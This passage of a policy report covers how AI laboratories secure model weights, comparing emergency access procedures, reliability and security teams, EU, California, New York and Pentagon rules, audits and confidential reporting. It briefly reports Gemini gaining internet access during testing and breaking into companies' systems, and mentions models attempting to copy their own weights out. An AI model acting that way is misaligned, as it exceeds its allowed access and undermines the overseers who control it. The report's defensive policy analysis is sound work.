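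A laboratory would do better to prepare a way to bypass its controls before an emergency. It could set up an emergency account that two people must open together, that expires after a few hours, and that records every command in a log neither of them can delete. Someone else should review the log the next day. The account should let engineers restart machines and replace faulty ones, but not copy the weights. Otherwise an attacker could cause an outage to get the account opened, then use it to copy them.

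Security controls can also conflict with diagnosing faults. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to weights, but Meta's engineers found a faulty server through 32 bad weights. A reviewed program could meet both needs by reporting the position of any extreme value and the server that produced it, without letting anyone read the other weights. Meta's tracing tool could conflict with RAND's SL4 limit, which is at most 100 GB a year for a trillion-weight model. The tool holds up to about 1 MB of data for each processor, so one snapshot of 32,000 processors could reach 32 GB. The laboratory would have to run the analysis inside the protected network and send out only the name of the suspect server.

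Frequent failures also make sabotage harder to spot. At one failure every 18 minutes, a cluster has 80 a day, and no security team can investigate each of them. Automatic restarts are the right response to nearly all of these, provided the system first saves the logs so that staff can look for patterns. Failures that recur on one server across different jobs suggest bad hardware, as with Meta's seven servers. Security staff should look into failures that recur in one person's jobs or with one version of the code.

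### One programme or separate ones

The best argument for a single programme is that nobody knows the cause when something first breaks. If reliability engineers and security staff keep separate logs and incident queues, each team may see only half of the evidence. Engineers should also not need two approvals to change a setting. And the benefits of reliability work are easier to see than those of security work. A manager who doubts that a state will steal the weights may still fund version records and protected checkpoints because the team lost a week of work in the last outage.

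Accidents can also become security incidents. A bug in an outside company's test environment gave Google's Gemini internet access, and the model then guessed its way into three companies' systems, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

However, reliability and security work have different goals. Reliability engineers try to reduce the average loss, and can accept a rare failure if preventing it costs more than repeating the work. Security staff can't reason that way about model weights, because a single theft may be permanent. A manager judged on how much of the day the cluster spends training has good reason to keep broad permissions and to treat odd events as glitches. SP 800-218A is also an incomplete basis for a joint programme. It states that it addresses only cybersecurity risk, and a developer could follow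 all of it without ever measuring how often its chips miscalculate.

Security and reliability teams can share one system for change approvals, version records, checkpoint storage and incident reports, but they should have separate authority. Reliability managers should not be able to waive limits on access to the weights, except through the emergency procedure, and each team should set its own targets. This is a judgement based on how the controls work, not on figures comparing laboratories that have tried each arrangement.

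Accidental failures and attacks should also be tested separately, because a system that survives random faults may still fail against an attacker who chooses the target. A group of ten researchers can't staff two programmes, but it can run both kinds of test. It could unplug a server during a run and, on another day, have a colleague secretly alter a stored checkpoint, timing how long it takes to notice each problem.

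## Whether developer security should be voluntary, and who checks it

Most guidance for AI developers lets them decide whether to run security tests and whether to share the results. For example, a laboratory that times how long its staff take to notice an altered checkpoint usually does so by choice, and it can keep the result to itself. NIST says that organisations don't have to use its overlays for AI and can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

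### Reasons to keep controls voluntary

Rules change more slowly than the methods they regulate. OpenAI changed how it contains its own agents at least twice between July and November 2026, so a detailed rule written in June would have been out of date by November. Rules can also take years to finalise, as did the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well defence contractors protect sensitive data. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces it from the defence act for the 2020 fiscal year to a final version in autumn 2025.

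Developers also differ too much for one set of instructions, since requirements that suit a large laboratory would shut down a university group.

A third worry is that companies will learn to produce documents rather than security, because documents are easier for inspectors to check. If a rule requires a yearly review of who can read the weights, a manager can sign a list of 400 names without removing any of them. The company has then complied without reducing the number of accounts a thief could use.

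These are better reasons to write rules carefully than to have none. A law can require a result, such as keeping out criminal groups, and leave the method to the company. It can also apply only to the largest developers.

### Reasons for legal duties

A developer does not bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $200 million and everybody else $2 billion, and a $30 million security programme would cut the chance of one this year from 6% to 1%. The programme would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $10 million, which is less than it costs. It would reduce the total expected loss, including everybody else's, by $110 million. Nobody can estimate these figures well for a real model, but the gap between the developer's losses and everybody's will be widest for models that could help someone cause mass harm.

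Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that accepts the delays of strict protection may fall behind one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to be careful. Imposing the same duty on both removes that disadvantage. The California State Senate gave this reason for SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, which it said would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". The argument holds only among companies the law covers, since a rival outside it can still skip strict protection.

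### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest security duty now in force. Providers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The duty covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

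The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives "adequate" a more definite meaning. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and most of the relevant providers have done so, according to the European Commission. Signatories must name the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that are not states. They must then meet a list of objectives, each with a suggested measure:

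- a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights;
- encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a dedicated security chip;
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs may access the weights;
- background checks on staff who could read or change the weights;
- sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, and checks of training data for tampering.

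The code lets a company replace a suggested measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it explains why. This addresses much of the complaint about fixed rules, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement. For example, the code calls for regular outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

The code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are free to download. The exemption should have covered only the measures against copying. A thief could simply download the better model, but a backdoor in the weaker one would do just as much harm to a hospital that relies on it, whether or not a better model is available.

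Providers have had to meet the Act's duties since 2 August 2025 for models released on or after that date, and have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. A separate law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act during 2026 but did not change the dates above, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

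Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before turning to fines, the AI Office prefers to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues. For companies that signed the code, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it, though signing does not prove that a company has met the Act's requirements.

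The reporting deadlines are a weakness for anyone worried about the development pipeline. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of these models, and should send the AI Office its general security framework within about five weeks of that notice. The detailed report on the particular model is due only when the model goes on the market. By then the weights may have been in storage for months, which is the period when most of the controls in the report are most important.

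### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must include practices to secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording covers sabotage as well as theft, and employees as well as outsiders, but it does not set a level of protection.

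New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act closely tracks California's in many respects. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), a difference from California that could matter more with time.

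| Rule | Who it covers | Security duty | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
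| New York's RAISE Act | Same revenue threshold | Publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Follow practices that the Pentagon must first set out | No deadline | None of its own; the contract's remedies apply |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. One maximum fine in California is one fortieth of the yearly cost of the 100-person security team in the earlier SL4 example. Bad publicity may worry a company more than the fine.

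Both laws also depend on what the company promises. A developer that writes that it will withstand state-backed hackers, then fails to install the measures it described, may have broken the law. It would be much harder to prove a violation by one that promised only "appropriate safeguards". The EU code reduces this problem by listing objectives that every signatory must meet.

Federal law may yet override or reinforce the state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA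 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). She has not released the full text.

### How voluntary guidance becomes a contract term

NIST cannot fine a developer that ignores SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, but a government customer can refuse to buy from that developer. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* explains that contractors must implement SP 800-53 under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. Once a contract cites the catalogue, the contractor has promised the customer to implement each control in it. According to the same briefing, procurement rules may also adopt SP 800-239, NIST's draft on AI data centres, once it is final.

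The US government can use the False Claims Act to recover money from contractors that misrepresent what they deliver. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reports a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had agreed to security terms but hadn't done the work to meet them.

However, a contract's security requirements apply only to the systems it covers. If a federal agency buys access to a laboratory's model as a cloud service, FedRAMP applies to that service but may not cover the cluster where the laboratory trains its next model, which a thief would probably rather steal.

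According to the law firm Skadden (2026), a proposed rule would extend SP 800-171, NIST's guide for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, from defence contractors to all federal contractors that hold it. The rule has a similar limit, because a laboratory could comply by keeping that information on a few well-guarded machines without making its checkpoints any safer.

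### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Section 1513 of the act, which became law on 18 December 2025, avoids this gap on paper. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers any AI system that the Defense Department acquires and the components used to develop it, including source code, weights, training data, details of methods and evaluation software. The department must write a security framework for these, drawing on NIST's SP 800 series where feasible, and then require contractors to follow it.

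Under Congress's risk-based framework, protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. The strictest tier must resemble the protection of the government's own national security systems. This is close to RAND's idea of matching protection to the attacker. The department must also weigh the benefits of security against the harm from slowing AI development, which is the main objection to strict security.

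The act set no deadline for any of this. It required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. Until the department finishes the framework and changes its contracts, section 1513 does not oblige developers to do anything.

The department was meant to build the framework on CMMC, which has become less demanding. In June 2026, the law firm Skadden still expected CMMC's second phase to begin in November, but the department has since suspended the requirements for assessments by outside firms. According to McDermott, another law firm, the CMMC rules remain in force and contractors must still assess themselves, report the results and affirm that they continue to comply. A false statement could lead to a lawsuit, but for now the department mostly relies on what contractors report about themselves.

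Security requirements set through procurement also don't cover companies that don't sell to the government. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May 2026, amid a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The theft of a leading developer's weights would be just as dangerous if the developer had no defence contract.

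### What outsiders can check

Outsiders may want to know whether a developer has a security policy, whether it follows that policy, and whether the resulting controls would stop an attacker. Each of these questions requires different evidence.

| Claim | Useful evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a policy | A published framework | Staff may not follow it |
| The company operates the control | Device settings, access lists and logs that an auditor has sampled | An attacker may use a route the control doesn't cover |
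| The control resists attack | A test team's attempt to copy a decoy checkpoint | A stronger or luckier attacker may succeed |

Published frameworks are the easiest evidence to get. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the security and safety measures in the code's third draft with the commitments and practices that leading AI companies had adopted voluntarily. Regulators can use such a comparison to see which requirements already have a precedent in the industry, but not to find out how many of a company's machines have the promised settings. Independent ratings that rely on public documents have the same limit, and may favour companies that write well about security.

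An audit can go further by inspecting the systems themselves. In the TanStack attack, for example, the two affected OpenAI devices still lacked a setting the company had already chosen. If 100 of a company's 5,000 laptops lacked such a setting, an auditor who inspected 25 at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all 100. Inspecting 150 would cut that chance to about 5%, and a program that queries every laptop would do better.

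Certification reduces an audit to a yes-or-no result that customers can use. Pentagon officials check a company's CMMC status in a government database before awarding a contract. National Law Review reports that a company with an approved plan to fix its remaining gaps can hold conditional status for up to 180 days, so a company can have a valid status before it has fixed every gap. CMMC also concerns the protection of government data, so it is weak evidence about the security of a developer's model weights.

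Only attempted break-ins directly test the last claim in the table. The EU code calls for "frequent red-teaming", in which a friendly team plays the attacker. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and a team that may not bribe staff, enter buildings or tamper with deliveries will leave several of them untried. The number of attempts matters too, because if each had a one-in-four chance of success, ten independent attempts would still all fail about 6% of the time.

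Little of this evidence is public. The review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research is one of the better examples, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Every audit should include a second visit, which the company should not be able to cancel if the first goes badly.

For the few developers whose models could do great harm if stolen, the law should require a test in which outsiders try to steal a decoy checkpoint, but leave the choice of defences to the developer. This answers the objection that security methods change, and a successful theft would be hard to conceal with paperwork. The auditors would need some protection from commercial pressure, since a firm that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work. Smaller developers could continue to follow voluntary guidance.

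### Disclosure and confidential reporting

Companies object that describing their defences helps people get past them. This is true of some details. If a laboratory discloses that an alarm goes off when an account reads 40 checkpoints in an hour, a thief can stay below that rate. If it publishes a list of the people who can copy the weights, a foreign agency can use the list to decide whom to approach. But disclosing that it encrypts its stored weights gives a thief almost no help, because any competent thief would assume it.

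The usual solution is to give the details to someone who will keep them secret. Companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office their unredacted security framework. Their model reports, which may omit only what national security law requires them to withhold, name the expected attackers, describe every security measure and explain how the measures meet the security goal. The AI Office also has ways to learn that a company has not implemented a control it described. Employees can report suspected violations through a secure tool, and businesses that build on another company's model have a separate channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

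Two US senators have proposed something similar for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Their bill, S. 5601, would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. Suppliers would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of weights, and would renew the report at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The security methods would stay voluntary, because suppliers could ignore the guidance that accompanies the reporting requirements (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

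An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has a useful definition of what to report, which includes stolen weights, poisoned data, altered checkpoints, compromised suppliers and a model's attempts to copy its weights out. Neither bill had become law when Vincent reported on the later one in October.

Confidential reporting carries a risk of its own, because an office that stores a full description of every leading laboratory's defences becomes an attractive target for the spies those defences are meant to stop. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive details at the laboratory and taking away only their conclusions. The laboratory should then have to preserve the original records, since the inspectors would have less to consult if a dispute arose later.

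The public also has to trust that the regulator reads what it receives and acts on it. A developer could support that trust without helping a thief by publishing which class of attacker it aims to stop, who last tested its defences and when, and whether the testers reached the weights. If they did, the developer could delay publishing that result until it had fixed the weakness, up to a set deadline.
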